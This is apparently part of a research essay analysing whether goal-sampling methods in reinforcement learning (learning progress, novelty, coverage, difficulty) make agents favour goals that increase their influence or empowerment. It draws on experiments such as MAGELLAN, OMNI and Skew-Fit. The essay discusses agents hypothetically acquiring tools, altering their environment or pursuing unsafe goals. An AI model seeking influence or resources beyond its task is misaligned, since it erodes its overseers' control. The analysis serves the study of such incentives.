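So far the example has assumed that the robot knows its exact success rates. In practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts, and luck makes the estimates vary. Suppose it compares the last 20 attempts at a goal with the 20 before. For a goal whose true success rate stays at c, the average apparent ALP with m attempts in each window is roughly

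0.8 × √(2c(1 − c)/m)

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates, and the factor of 0.8 converts it into an average absolute difference. For the screen pattern, c is 0.3 and m is 20, so its apparent ALP averages about 0.12, although its true ALP is zero. The key's apparent ALP averages about 0.14, above its true value of 0.1, because luck inflates it too. If every goal scored exactly its average, the screen's random flicker would get about 22% of the robot's practice, nearly as much as the 25% for the key, which is a useful skill.

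If the agent never succeeds at a goal, every estimate is exactly zero and the error disappears. An LP sampler is therefore much better at avoiding impossible goals than goals that are sometimes achieved by luck. Difficulty signals have trouble with goals achieved by luck even when the estimates are exact.

More attempts reduce the error, but slowly. With 2,048 attempts per window, the screen's apparent ALP would fall to about 0.011. Another remedy is to keep the sign of the change. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) describes a sampler that averages the agent's gains and losses before choosing what to practise, so lucky and unlucky runs tend to cancel out. However, the sampler then no longer prioritises goals that the agent is forgetting.

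A designer can also pool attempts at similar goals, as in GRIMGEP, a 2023 system by Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer for agents that work from images. According to Gaven and colleagues, GRIMGEP compresses the goals into a simpler space and divides that space into regions. If a region contained fifty screen patterns with 20 attempts each, their combined success rate would be based on 1,000 attempts, and the apparent ALP would drop to about 0.016. The sampler could then identify the region as one where practice makes no difference, and concentrate on regions that the agent can control.

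But pooling can also hide a control goal. If the key shared a region with nine screen patterns, its improvement of ten percentage points would raise the region's average success rate by only one point. Gaven and colleagues object more generally that grouping can mask differences in competence within a group.

### A zoo with a technology tree

MAGELLAN estimates learning progress for thousands of goals without sorting them into fixed groups. Gaven and colleagues tested it in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. The agent reads a list of objects in the scene and chooses actions such as going to an object, grasping it or releasing it. It can carry two objects at a time.

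The objects depend on one another in a technology tree. Releasing water on a seed grows a plant, releasing the plant on a baby herbivore grows the herbivore, and releasing the grown herbivore on a baby carnivore grows the carnivore. A goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, so "grow lion" is impossible in a scene without water.

| Type of goal | Share of goals in the experiment | Fewest actions needed |
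|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | – |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 |

Of the roughly 19.5 million combinations of instruction and scene, 92% are impossible. Gaven and colleagues drew 25,000 for training and reduced the impossible share to 80%, because random exploration would otherwise have taken too long to find anything learnable. Only a few dozen of these goals involved growing a carnivore. Once the sampler was choosing goals uniformly at random only 20% of the time, those random choices would have picked a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 episodes.

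The agent was Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, trained with reinforcement learning. A second version of the same model predicted the agent's chance of success from the text of a goal. The researchers kept older copies of this predictor and calculated ALP as the difference between the newest copy's prediction and the oldest's. Because the predictor represents related goals similarly, a success at growing carrots also changes its prediction for growing tomatoes.

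The researchers compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals. One sampled goals uniformly, and another tracked ALP separately for each goal. The third tracked ALP for groups the researchers had defined in advance, with one group for each type of achievable goal and one for all the impossible goals. They left out a version that regularly tested the agent on every goal. One round of tests on 25,000 goals would have taken about 51 million attempts if each estimate used 2,048 attempts, as it did for groups.

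The researchers trained each method for 500,000 episodes with eight random seeds. Every 5,000 episodes, they tested the agent on 64 goals of each achievable type and counted a type as mastered when the success rate passed 90%. All the methods did about equally well on grasping. Among the methods without predefined goal groups, only MAGELLAN mastered all four types. The method that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. This is unsurprising, since 500,000 episodes spread evenly over 25,000 goals allow only 20 attempts at each.

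The method with predefined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. When it explored at random, it chose among five groups, so it spent only a fifth of that exploration on impossible goals, compared with four fifths for MAGELLAN. On unseen goals, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 11 percentage points on average, close to the 9 points for the method with predefined groups. The method that tracked each goal separately had no information about unseen goals and assumed a success rate of zero, which gave an average error of 53 points.

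In another test, the researchers replaced all the goals with unseen ones partway through training. If the agent was learning to grow carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept practising carnivore goals. If no goal was showing progress, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and the method with predefined groups found learnable goals sooner.

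The agent learned to grasp objects first, then to grow plants, herbivores and finally carnivores. Each type of goal needs more actions than the previous one, and the agent can't grow a carnivore until it can grow a herbivore, so its success rate and ALP on carnivores stay at zero until then. An LP sampler would follow the same order even if none of these goals raised the agent's empowerment, so the order doesn't show that the agent became more interested in control as training went on.

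One would also not expect this order from a preference for goals that open up options. The agent can use a grown plant to grow a herbivore and a grown herbivore to grow a carnivore, but a grown carnivore has no further use in the tree, and the agent learned the carnivore goals last.

A fairer comparison in Little-Zoo is between growing a carrot beside a baby cow and growing one beside a desk. Both take the same number of actions, but only the first lets the agent then grow the cow, so an agent that favoured control would practise it more often. Gaven and colleagues break down each method's sampling only by goal type, and both carrot goals are the same type, so their results do not show whether any method favoured the carrot beside the cow.

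### What earlier robots practised, and when

Older experiments show a similar order in robots. The simulated arm in CURIOUS had four groups of goals: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a target, placing the cube at a point in space, and stacking it on a second cube. In the single run that Colas and colleagues show in detail, the arm learned them in that order. Its LP on reaching was already small after 10,000 episodes, while LP on placing and stacking stayed small until about episode 35,000. The confound is the same as in Little-Zoo, since an arm that can't control its gripper can't push or stack anything.

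The run also shows that absolute LP (ALP) can return the sampler to skills the arm is losing. Around episode 80,000 the arm became worse at placing the cube, its ALP for that group of goals rose, and the sampler returned to it. In a controlled test, the researchers let the arm learn to push one cube, then shifted its perception of that cube. Arms that sampled by ALP regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for arms that chose groups at random. ALP would also send a robot back to practise with a key if it became clumsy with it, but it would do the same for a stunt, so this effect doesn't in itself favour goals that increase influence.

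Colas and colleagues also added up to seven groups of impossible goals, involving cubes that moved randomly outside the arm's reach. With seven such groups and four achievable ones, a uniform sampler spends only 4/11 (36%) of its time on goals the arm can learn. The advantage of sampling by LP increased with the number of impossible groups. This is good evidence that LP filters for controllability, but all four achievable groups were controllable, so it isn't evidence about which of them a sampler would favour for the influence they bring.

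Forestier and colleagues tested a humanoid robot in a setting where some objects could be used to control others. The robot sat in front of two joysticks. The right joystick moved a second, toy-like robot, which could hit a ball that controlled a light and a sound. The left joystick controlled nothing. There were also eight distractors, two of which moved at random. The researchers gave the humanoid a separate goal space for each of the 15 objects and did not mark any as tools.

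The learning progress estimate for an object stayed at zero until the robot first controlled it, so the robot rarely chose to practise with objects it had not yet controlled. It then moved from easier objects to more complex ones. The left joystick, which had no effect on anything else, was the easiest object to reach. An empowerment maximiser that could sense the toy robot, the ball, the light and the sound would have had a reason to prefer the right joystick once it understood how that joystick worked.

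The useless left joystick still helped the robot find the useful right one. While practising with the left joystick, the robot moved the right one on about 5% of attempts, compared with almost none while practising hand movements. When it then practised with the right joystick, it moved the toy robot on about 15% of attempts. So a goal can help an agent learn without giving it any lasting influence over the world.

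Robots that chose among the goal spaces at random explored about as well as those that used learning progress, and only these two kinds discovered the light and the sound. Finding a chain of tools therefore did not require a preference for tools, or even for learnable goals. The evidence is limited to only three runs of 5,000 movements for each of these methods.

### Learnable but pointless

If learning progress favoured influence, it would help an agent avoid the many things it could learn that don't help it do anything else. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft* in which agents collect materials and make tools. The paper labelled 15 tasks from the game's technology tree as interesting and 90 numerical variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, as boring. It also included 1,023 tasks that were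 treated as impossible, with a fixed success rate of zero.

Each method had ten training runs of 100 million steps. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. OMNI combines learning progress with a language model's predictions of which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplies the weight of the remaining tasks by 0.001.

| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned, of all kinds | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
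|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 4 | 3 |
| By LP | 55 | 9 |
| By LP and interestingness (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

The LP sampler did much better than uniform sampling, which spent over 90% of its practice on impossible tasks. But it also practised boring tasks whenever their success rates changed. Judging by the figures, it learned about half of the boring tasks and three fifths of the interesting ones. With 90 boring tasks and 15 interesting ones, a sampler that treated all learnable tasks alike would give the interesting ones only 14% of its practice. The language model's filter would raise that share to over 99% if the model labelled every task correctly.

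Zhang and colleagues measured human ideas of what is interesting, which are not the same as empowerment. An agent with nine pieces of wood may be able to make more things than an agent with one, so some of the boring tasks could count as control goals. A variation of the experiment avoids this problem by adding tasks that differ only in name, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood". Achieving either leaves the agent in the same situation, so the second task can't add any influence. OMNI again did significantly better than LP alone.

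The OMNI paper also used BabyAI, a grid world with keys and locked doors. LP alone learned 4 of its 1,364 tasks, OMNI learned 8 and uniform sampling learned 1. Although the keys and doors make BabyAI seem suited to a search for drift, the sampler could not have favoured keys over balls, because it treated "go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" as the same task.

### What the key unlocks

When all the goals in the goal space are achievable, combining the sampling rule with the definition of drift gives a simple expression for the excess share of control goals:

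D = (1 − ε) × (|C|/|A|) × (average ALP of control goals / average ALP of all goals − 1)

As before, |C|/|A| is the proportion of achievable goals that are control goals. D is positive only while the agent's success rates on control goals are changing faster than average. This depends on the environment and on what the agent has already learned. D could stay positive for much of training if every key in a building opened a room containing another, harder key, but it would soon become negative if keys were easy and acrobatics were hard.

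Under the formula, a goal's score does not depend on what the goal unlocks. Suppose the robot has mastered all its original goals except the screen pattern, and can now use the key to reach the second room. Four new goals there become learnable, and its success rate on each rises by ten percentage points per period. With eight goals in total and 20% uniform practice, each new goal gets 22.5% of the practice. The key gets 2.5%, the minimum, even though it made all four new goals possible. While the robot was learning to use the key, the key's score would also have been the same if the door had led to an empty cupboard.

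The robot may still fetch the key often to reach the second room. This is not drift, because the policy is using the key to achieve other goals. An agent that planned for future learning progress could value the key for the practice it makes possible, but the samplers described here score each goal only on its own recent learning progress.

MAGELLAN's predictor generalises its estimates of learning progress between similar goals. If the robot were improving at fetching a red key, the predictor might raise its estimate of learning progress for fetching a blue key, even if the blue key opened nothing.

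Control goals can also become common because of how the agent gets its list of goals. In *OMNI*'s simulated kitchen experiments, a language model proposed new tasks, and one example included picking up a knife. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* describes a similar system in which a language model writes goals as code and the agent samples them by LP. If the model proposed many goals involving tools and keys, the agent would practise with them often, but the baseline for measuring drift would also rise.

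## Do novelty and coverage objectives amount to empowerment?

Learning progress has no direct mathematical link to empowerment, but coverage does. An agent that sets itself a wide range of goals and reliably reaches them scores highly on a quantity with the same formula as empowerment. This quantity measures how much an agent can bring about from where it starts, and a sampler can raise it without preferring goals that add to the agent's influence. An agent built only to seek variety therefore need not go after keys and gates as an empowerment maximiser would.

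### Giving rare states more weight

A novelty sampler keeps a record of the states the agent has encountered and draws its goals mostly from the rare ones. In a small grid, it can count visits. This fails with camera images, because almost every image is new in some detail, so the sampler needs to treat similar images as the same state. One method tested in *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) shrinks each image to 3×3 pixels, reduces the number of colours and counts the resulting thumbnails.

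Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, use a generative model instead, a neural network that learns to produce images like the ones it has seen and can estimate how probable a given image is. They want the robot to draw goals evenly from every state it could be in. It can't do so directly, since it doesn't know which states exist and a random array of pixels almost never shows a real room. Skew-Fit approaches the even distribution in rounds:

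1. The robot draws goals from the current model, tries to reach them and records the states it visits.
2. The algorithm gives each recorded state s the weight q(s)^α, where q(s) is the model's estimate of its probability and α is a negative number. Rare states get the largest weights.
3. It resamples the recorded states according to these weights and fits a new model to the result.
4. The robot draws its next goals from the new model or from the resampled states, and the cycle repeats.

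Suppose a door is open in 10% of the recorded states and closed in the rest, and the robot always reaches its goals. With α = −1, the weights exactly cancel the imbalance, and half of the next goals show an open door. With α = −0.5, the share rises gradually from 10% to 25%, then 37% and 43%, and approaches 50%. A designer might prefer the slower version because the model's estimates for rare states are unreliable.

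Pong and colleagues prove that the goal distribution converges to the uniform one under conditions that include unlimited samples in each round, an α close enough to zero and a model whose estimates correlate with how often the robot visits each state. The states the policy reaches must also be at least as varied as its goals, and it must have some chance of reaching every state, because a robot that never gets the door open will not learn to sample open doors.

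Using Skew-Fit, a robot arm learned to open a real door from camera images alone, with no reward for opening it. It opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. Without Skew-Fit, the same system began to open the door only after five hours. In a simulated task with a ball, the robot using Skew-Fit picked up the ball more and more often, while the rate for the other methods hardly rose after the first 100,000 time steps.

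The uniform distribution that Skew-Fit converges to is also the baseline for measuring drift. The share of open-door goals starts below that baseline, because an untrained robot rarely opens doors, and rises to it. In the notation used earlier, D goes from negative to zero. A sampler that achieves perfect coverage has no drift, whatever the goals are, although someone watching these robots might conclude that they had developed a preference for opening and grasping things.

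### The same formula, with goals as inputs

Pong and colleagues derive their method from two requirements. The robot should end up in many different states, so the uncertainty H(S) about its final state S should be large. A user should also be able to determine that state by giving the robot a goal G, so the uncertainty that remains once the goal is known, H(S|G), should be small. The difference between the two is the mutual information between states and goals. As Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain, mutual information is symmetric, so

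I(S;G) = H(S) − H(S|G) = H(G) − H(G|S)

The right-hand side is easier to work with because the agent chooses its own goals and can make H(G) large by choosing them broadly. H(G|S) is the uncertainty about which goal the agent was pursuing, given where it ended up, and it is zero if the agent always reaches its goal.

*Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) trains an agent on this quantity and describes a game between an imitator and a teacher. The imitator receives a goal and has a fixed number of actions to communicate it. The teacher sees the final state and has to work out the goal.

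In a room of four cells with evenly drawn goals, H(G) is 2 bits. If the robot always reaches its goal, I(S;G) is also 2 bits, but it falls sharply as the robot becomes less reliable. If the robot reaches the right cell 90% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other three at random, I(S;G) is about 1.4 bits. At 50% success it is only about 0.2 bits, and if the robot ignores its goals it is zero.

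The 2 bits match the empowerment of the earlier robot that could reach four cells. Replacing actions with goals in the empowerment formula gives the maximum of I(S;G) over all ways of choosing goals. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) define empowerment this way for agents that pursue goals in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, and interpret it as roughly the size of the set of goals the agent can achieve. The action and goal versions agree if the world has no noise and the policy is perfect. In a noisy world they can differ because a policy, unlike a fixed sequence of actions, can correct its course.

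Goal samplers used in practice match empowerment less closely. Pitis and colleagues point out that their method, MEGA, spreads out all the goals the agent has ever achieved, whereas empowerment concerns what its current policy can achieve. They think this is an advantage in training, because an agent that learns from old experience doesn't have to practise the distribution of goals it is ultimately meant to master. MEGA therefore sends the agent to the least visited of the goals it has already reached.

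### From an analogy to a bound

Calculating H(G|S) exactly requires the probability that the agent was pursuing each goal, given its final state, which is usually intractable. The standard solution is to replace this probability with a guess, q(g|s). Any guess gives a lower bound:

I(S;G) ≥ H(G) + average of log q(g|s)

In *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) consider the case where the guess is a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on the place where the agent ended up. The logarithm of a bell curve is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so the last term rewards the agent in proportion to −‖g − s‖²/σ², a common reward for getting close to a goal. A robot that learns to reach assigned positions with this reward is therefore already maximising a lower bound on the mutual information, even if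 its designer did not intend it to.

Choi and colleagues call this bound very loose because the guess doesn't adapt to the agent. A more important limit for the question of drift is that the designer fixes the goal distribution in this derivation, so H(G) is constant and only the policy learns. The result therefore connects empowerment with reaching goals but not with choosing them.

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) lets the agent choose as well. The agent draws goals evenly from a box of positions, and learns how large the box should be and where to put it. For an agent starting in state s₀, the objective is

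H(Z|s₀) + average of log q(z|s₀, sₙ)

where z is a goal and sₙ is the state after n actions. The first term rewards a large box and the second rewards a box full of goals that the agent can achieve. The agent alternates between practising goals in and near the current box and adjusting the box to fit what it can now reach.

A constructed example of a robot in a corridor illustrates the trade-off. The robot can reach any point in the first 10 metres but nothing beyond, and σ is 1 metre. Doubling the length of the box adds 1 bit to the first term. Each goal beyond 10 metres lowers the second term by an amount that grows with the square of its distance past that mark. The best box is about 11.4 metres long, so only about the last 1.4 metres are unreachable.

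The boxes can be stacked, so that each level sets subgoals for the one below. With three levels of boxes and a top policy trained to use them, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach assigned goals in an area 800 units by 800. The longest journeys took over 13 minutes. An earlier skill-learning method had only partly covered an area 30 by 30. However, the box grows only into neighbouring regions that the agent can reach, and *Hierarchical Empowerment* warns that the method therefore fails in mazes. A wall with a locked gate would probably stop it too, so the goal sampler here that follows the empowerment formula most closely may be one of the least likely to open a gate.

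### Every goal counts the same

In both formulas, the starting state is fixed, and the agent optimizes its goals and policy for that state. This raises its effective empowerment but doesn't make it look for a state with higher potential empowerment. The empowerment-gain rule does make it look for one, by comparing the situations that different goals would leave it in.

The entropy H(G) can't be used for that comparison because it depends only on how often the agent draws each goal, not on what the goal is. Suppose a sampler draws "key in the tray" 30% of the time and "stand in the corner" 10% of the time. Swapping these two figures would leave H(G) unchanged. If the robot reaches both goals perfectly, H(G|S) stays at zero, so I(S;G) doesn't change either. Both samplers score the same on the objective, so it can't be what makes one of them prefer the key.

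The difference is clearest for goals that reduce the agent's influence. An empowerment maximiser avoids the one-cell pit in the earlier room, but a coverage sampler treats it as another rarely visited state to reach. If the room resets after each attempt, the sampler will eventually choose the pit as a goal as often as any other cell. Without resets, the robot will stay in the pit once it gets there.

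Pitis and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated block-stacking task where the table had no edges to stop blocks from falling off. After about five million steps, the agent began to pursue difficult goals that lay off the table, and its performance deteriorated. A block on the floor is probably out of the arm's reach, so an empowerment maximiser with a good model would have had a reason to keep the blocks on the table. Pitis and colleagues take this behaviour as a sign that intrinsically motivated agents may set themselves unsafe goals. That seems right, but here the danger comes from the agent's indifference to losing control of the blocks.

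Researchers who want an agent to act on its surroundings have given it a separate reward for doing so. *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (2021) maximises the mutual information between the agent's own state and the state of the objects around it, which encourages the agent to move them. The paper contrasts this objective with I(S;G), the mutual information between states and goals, which has the agent try to reach a particular goal in each episode, and suggests adding the two. Adding them would be less useful if reaching varied goals already made an agent seek influence.

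### Counting the cells behind a gate

Coverage can still produce behaviour that looks like a pursuit of control if much of the world lies behind something the agent has to open. In a constructed example, a robot starts among 20 cells on the near side of a closed gate, and its goals are the cells it could stand in. Once the robot opens the gate, it stays open until the room resets. The horizon of the empowerment calculation is long enough for the robot to reach any accessible cell, but too short for it to open the gate.

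| Constructed example | 80 cells behind the gate | 5 cells behind the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uniformly drawn goals that require the gate | 80% | 20% |
| Empowerment with the gate closed | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Empowerment with the gate open | 6.6 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Gain from opening the gate | +2.3 bits | +0.3 bits |
| Share of goals requiring the gate under an empowerment-gain rule | 100% | 100% |

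A robot with perfect coverage opens the gate on 80% of its attempts in the first building and 20% in the second, because those are the shares of cells beyond the gate. A robot following the empowerment-gain rule favours opening the gate in both buildings, since every cell on the near side has a gain of zero. The two robots would be hard to tell apart in the first building but would behave quite differently in the second.

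Achieving any goal behind the gate leaves the gate open, so all of these goals count as control goals. The baselines for drift are 80% in the first building and 20% in the second, and the coverage sampler has an excess of zero in both. The empowerment sampler exceeds the baseline by 20 points in the first building and by 80 in the second. The building with the small back room is therefore the better place to look for a difference between the two kinds of agent.

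These shares also depend on how the designer describes the building. Suppose the robot's map of the first building divides each near-side cell into 16 squares and leaves the far side as it was. There are now 320 goals on the near side and 80 behind the gate, so a uniform sampler opens the gate for only 20% of its goals, down from 80%, even though the building itself hasn't changed. The empowerment-gain rule still favours the gate, but the gain falls to 0.3 bits if the robot can steer accurately enough to use the squares.

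If the robot can't steer that accurately, the full mutual-information objective and its entropy half favour different ways of sampling goals. A robot that aims for one square and lands in a random square of the same cell can still bring about only 100 outcomes at will. The finer map adds 4 bits of apparent choice to each near-side goal, but it also adds 4 bits of uncertainty about which square the robot was aiming for. I(S;G) reaches its maximum, 6.6 bits, when the sampler treats each original cell as one goal and aims behind the gate 80% of the time. A sampler that only maximises entropy draws all 400 goals evenly, which gives about 5.4 bits.

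Pitis and colleagues recognise this weakness. For continuous goals, stretching one coordinate changes the entropy, and they suspect that MEGA did well largely because its goals were meaningful quantities such as block positions. When a robot learns from images, a neural network's measure of image similarity replaces the designer's map. Whether the robot spends much of its time on gates may then depend on how different a gate's two sides look in the camera images.

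Samplers that choose the least visited goals can also overshoot the baseline for a while. Suppose the robot in the second building has visited each near-side cell 50 times when it first gets through the gate. If it then always aims for the least visited cell and always succeeds, it will spend about 250 attempts on the five cells behind the gate. During this period its share of control goals is 100%, which is 80 points above the baseline, and the share then returns to 20%. This meets the definition of drift while it lasts, but the robot would have done the same for five cells it had not noticed behind a curtain.

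### Noise, and the missing half of the objective

Some goals are rare because nobody can bring them about deliberately. Suppose the first building, with its original map, has a screen on the near side that shows one of 900 patterns at random whenever the robot looks at it. Watching the screen is a different state from standing in any of the cells, so if each pattern is a possible goal, there are now 1,000 goals.

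| How the robot draws its goals (constructed example) | H(G) | H(G given S) | I(S;G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from the 100 cells | 6.6 bits | 0 | 6.6 bits |
| Evenly from the cells and all 900 patterns | 10.0 bits | 8.8 bits | 1.1 bits |

An entropy maximiser scores higher on entropy with the patterns as goals, and it spends 90% of its attempts in front of the screen. The full objective penalises the patterns heavily, because the final state shows that the robot was aiming for some pattern but not which one, so nearly all the added variety is lost. Under the full objective, the best use of the screen is to treat "look at the screen" as a single goal and choose it about 1% of the time.

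Kovač and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with three rooms, where the robot could switch on a television that showed random photographs from a set of 50,000, changing about every ten steps. They compared three novelty samplers with versions of them that first chose a region of the goal space by learning progress and then looked for novelty only within it. The score measured how well the objects in view at the end of an attempt matched those in the goal image, where 1 is a perfect match.

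| Sampler | Goals showing the television on | Same, with learning progress | Score | Same, with learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting thumbnails | 80% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 45% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 23% | 15% | 0.37 | 0.54 |

All three novelty samplers were drawn to the television, and as training went on, the robots lost skills they had already learned. Skew-Fit favours rare states more strongly with α = −0.75 than with α = −0.25, yet it chose the television less often with α = −0.75. The results varied widely across the 15 runs of each method, so the order of the two settings is uncertain.

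Using regions also helped, even without learning progress. When Kovač and colleagues chose regions at random, the thumbnail-counting robot still didn't sample the television too often, because it no longer weighed each photograph individually against everything else. But it explored less of the building, since many of the regions consisted of views from its starting position.

Skew-Fit has this problem even though Pong and colleagues derived it from the full objective, because they split that objective between the policy and the sampler. The policy learns to reduce H(G|S), while the sampler increases H(G) and receives no penalty for choosing goals that the policy can't achieve. Under the convergence proof, the sampler's goals become evenly spread over all valid states. Every photograph on the television is a valid state, so a sampler that keeps returning to the television is consistent with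 the proof.

Designers can restore some of the half of empowerment that these objectives leave out. MEGA discards candidate goals that the agent seems unlikely to achieve, then chooses the least visited of the rest. Choi and colleagues instead let the agent learn the width σ separately for each dimension of its goals. They tested this on a simulated point that random gusts pushed in one direction. The learned width was 0.37 in the calm direction and 1.65 in the windy one, so errors in the calm direction counted about four and a half times as much. Learning the widths makes the policy concentrate on what it can control, but it doesn't change which goals the agent samples.

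Without such a correction, noise pulls a coverage sampler away from control goals. In the example with 900 patterns, the 80 cells behind the gate make up only 8% of the robot's goals, though they are 80% of the cells it can reliably reach. With that 80% as the baseline, the excess is minus 72 percentage points. Removing the patterns from the list would make the robot visit the gate ten times as often, but this would only bring the share of goals behind the gate back to the baseline.

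## What do competence and difficulty signals favour?

Competence and difficulty signals use only an agent's current success rate, whereas learning progress depends on how that rate changes. A competence signal favours goals the agent usually achieves, and a difficulty signal favours goals it often fails. Either signal can make a sampler choose control goals more or less often, depending on how hard those goals are.

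### Rewarding success and rewarding difficulty

Lintunen and colleagues describe how an agent can measure its own performance by its estimated progress towards a goal. One of their examples, RIG, compresses the agent's observations into a short code and draws its goals from the space of codes. The reward is minus the distance between the goal's code and that of the current situation. This works for training the policy, which has to pursue whatever goal it receives. If the same reward also trained the sampler, the easiest way to get the maximum reward would be to choose the current situation as the goal.

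Designers often give the sampler a difficulty signal instead. Colas and colleagues describe GoalGAN, which trains a neural network to generate goals whose success rate falls in an intermediate range. Other systems in their survey train a separate policy to propose goals and reward it for goals that are neither too easy nor impossible.

One simple difficulty score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is half the probability that two attempts at the goal have different results. An agent that learns by comparing its successes with its failures needs some of each, which is the argument for preferring goals with a success rate near 50%. Another score is 1 − p, except that impossible goals score zero.

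| Success rate p | Competence, p | p(1 − p) | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

If p is the agent's probability of achieving a goal, p(1 − p) gives the same value to a goal it achieves 10% of the time as to one it achieves 90% of the time, whereas 1 − p gives the harder goal nine times the value of the easier one.

These formulas depend only on the success rate so, like learning progress, they have no term for influence. *CompassPlay* (2026), which trains language models on tasks they set themselves, similarly objects that a reward based only on success rate can't distinguish equally hard tasks that teach different things.

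The earlier example with four goals shows how this affects a sampler. After the first period, the robot's success rates were 30% for the screen pattern, 100% for the block arrangement, 50% for the stunt and 30% for the key. Suppose the sampler draws goals in proportion to their scores.

| Score (constructed example) | Screen pattern | Block arrangement | Stunt | Key | Key's excess over 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
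| p | 14% | 48% | 24% | 14% | −19 points |
| p(1 − p) | 31% | 0% | 37% | 31% | −2 points |
| 1 − p | 37% | 0% | 26% | 37% | +4 points |

The key and the random screen get equal shares in every row because both have a 30% success rate. One system in the survey by Colas and colleagues multiplies 1 − p by absolute learning progress. This would separate the two goals, cutting the screen's share to zero and giving the key 32%.

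Difficulty scores can also produce a lasting excess. Suppose the key's hook is so awkward that the robot never succeeds more than 30% of the time, while it masters the stunt completely. Under either difficulty score, the key and the screen each get half the practice, and the key stays 17 points above the baseline indefinitely. This meets the definition of drift, and it doesn't fade as a passing stage of learning would. But the robot would keep practising the stunt just as much if the stunt were the unreliable goal. If tools and locks are harder to handle than everything else, a difficulty sampler could look very much like an influence seeker.

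### When a resource raises the score

Resources can increase control indirectly, since one tool can raise the success rate on many goals. The table shows how much each block goal's score would change if the robot could fit a magnet to its gripper and keep it between attempts.

| Success rate without and with the magnet (constructed example) | Change in p | Change in p(1 − p) | Change in 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
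| 0% to 20% | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.80 |
| 40% to 60% | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 50% to 95% | +0.45 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

With ten block goals, the total changes are ten times as large. An agent that maximises competence always gains from the magnet. An agent that maximises difficulty gains if the magnet makes impossible goals achievable, but loses if it makes half-learned goals easy. The difficulty-maximising agent would therefore have a reason to collect tools for a while and then to leave them alone.

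Most goal samplers can't take this route because, like the learning-progress samplers, they give the magnet no credit for later successes with blocks. For the route to work, the sampler would have to maximise its total score over a long series of goals, and the magnet would have to persist across resets. Even then, an agent that is free to choose easy goals can get the maximum competence score without any tools. The incentive to acquire resources should be stronger when someone else fixes the list of goals and the agent has to do well on all of them.

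Making the world more predictable can also raise competence. If a draught slams the door and knocks over the robot's blocks, wedging the door shut might raise its success at stacking from 60% to 90%. The competence score rises by 0.3, but p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 to 0.09, so a difficulty maximiser would score higher by leaving the door unwedged. It's also unclear whether wedging the door counts as a control goal, because removing noise tends to raise empowerment, but shutting the door closes off the second room. Colas and colleagues list a related signal, negative surprise, which rewards an agent when events match its expectations. A robot with that signal could wedge the door, or it could move to a quiet corner and stay there.

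### Ice and steam in a text world

In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared sampling goals of intermediate difficulty with sampling goals at random in ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation of household science. They confined the agent to the kitchen, where it typically had about 800 valid actions at each step. Each goal was a phrase, such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieved it when the phrase appeared in the room's description.

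The 14 goals progressed from opening the freezer and turning on the sink to making ice and steam. After each attempt, a simulated "social peer" told the agent which goals it had achieved, and the agent could then choose those goals itself. An agent acting at random for 800,000 steps would have found water 473 times but never ice or steam.

The intermediate-difficulty sampler gave each goal a weight that peaked at 1.2 when the success rate was 50%. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign needed for this peak.) The weight never fell below 0.2, so the agent still sometimes tried very easy and very hard goals. The agent could also take five random actions at the end of an attempt and move on to another goal without a reset. The fair comparison is therefore with an agent that had both of these exploration aids but drew its goals uniformly.

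| Goal sampling | Exploration aids | Score, all goals | Score, hard goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 71.9 ± 16.5 | 50.5 ± 47.5 |
| Uniform | Both | 77.8 ± 8.8 | 55.5 ± 43.6 |
| Intermediate difficulty | Both | 87.3 ± 5.0 | 76.4 ± 36.5 |

Each figure is an average over ten runs of 800,000 steps. Hard goals are those that require the agent to get water first. If the spreads are standard deviations across runs, the 9.5-point difference on all goals is about three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The 21-point difference on hard goals is only a little over one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

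Water is the closest equivalent here to the robot's key, since the agent needs it to make ice and steam. A sampler that favours influence would keep choosing it. An intermediate-difficulty sampler favours water while the agent sometimes fails to get it, then moves on to ice and steam, which aren't needed for any further goal. The scores measure what the agents could do at the end, not how often they chose each goal, so they don't show whether the share of water goals ever exceeded the baseline.

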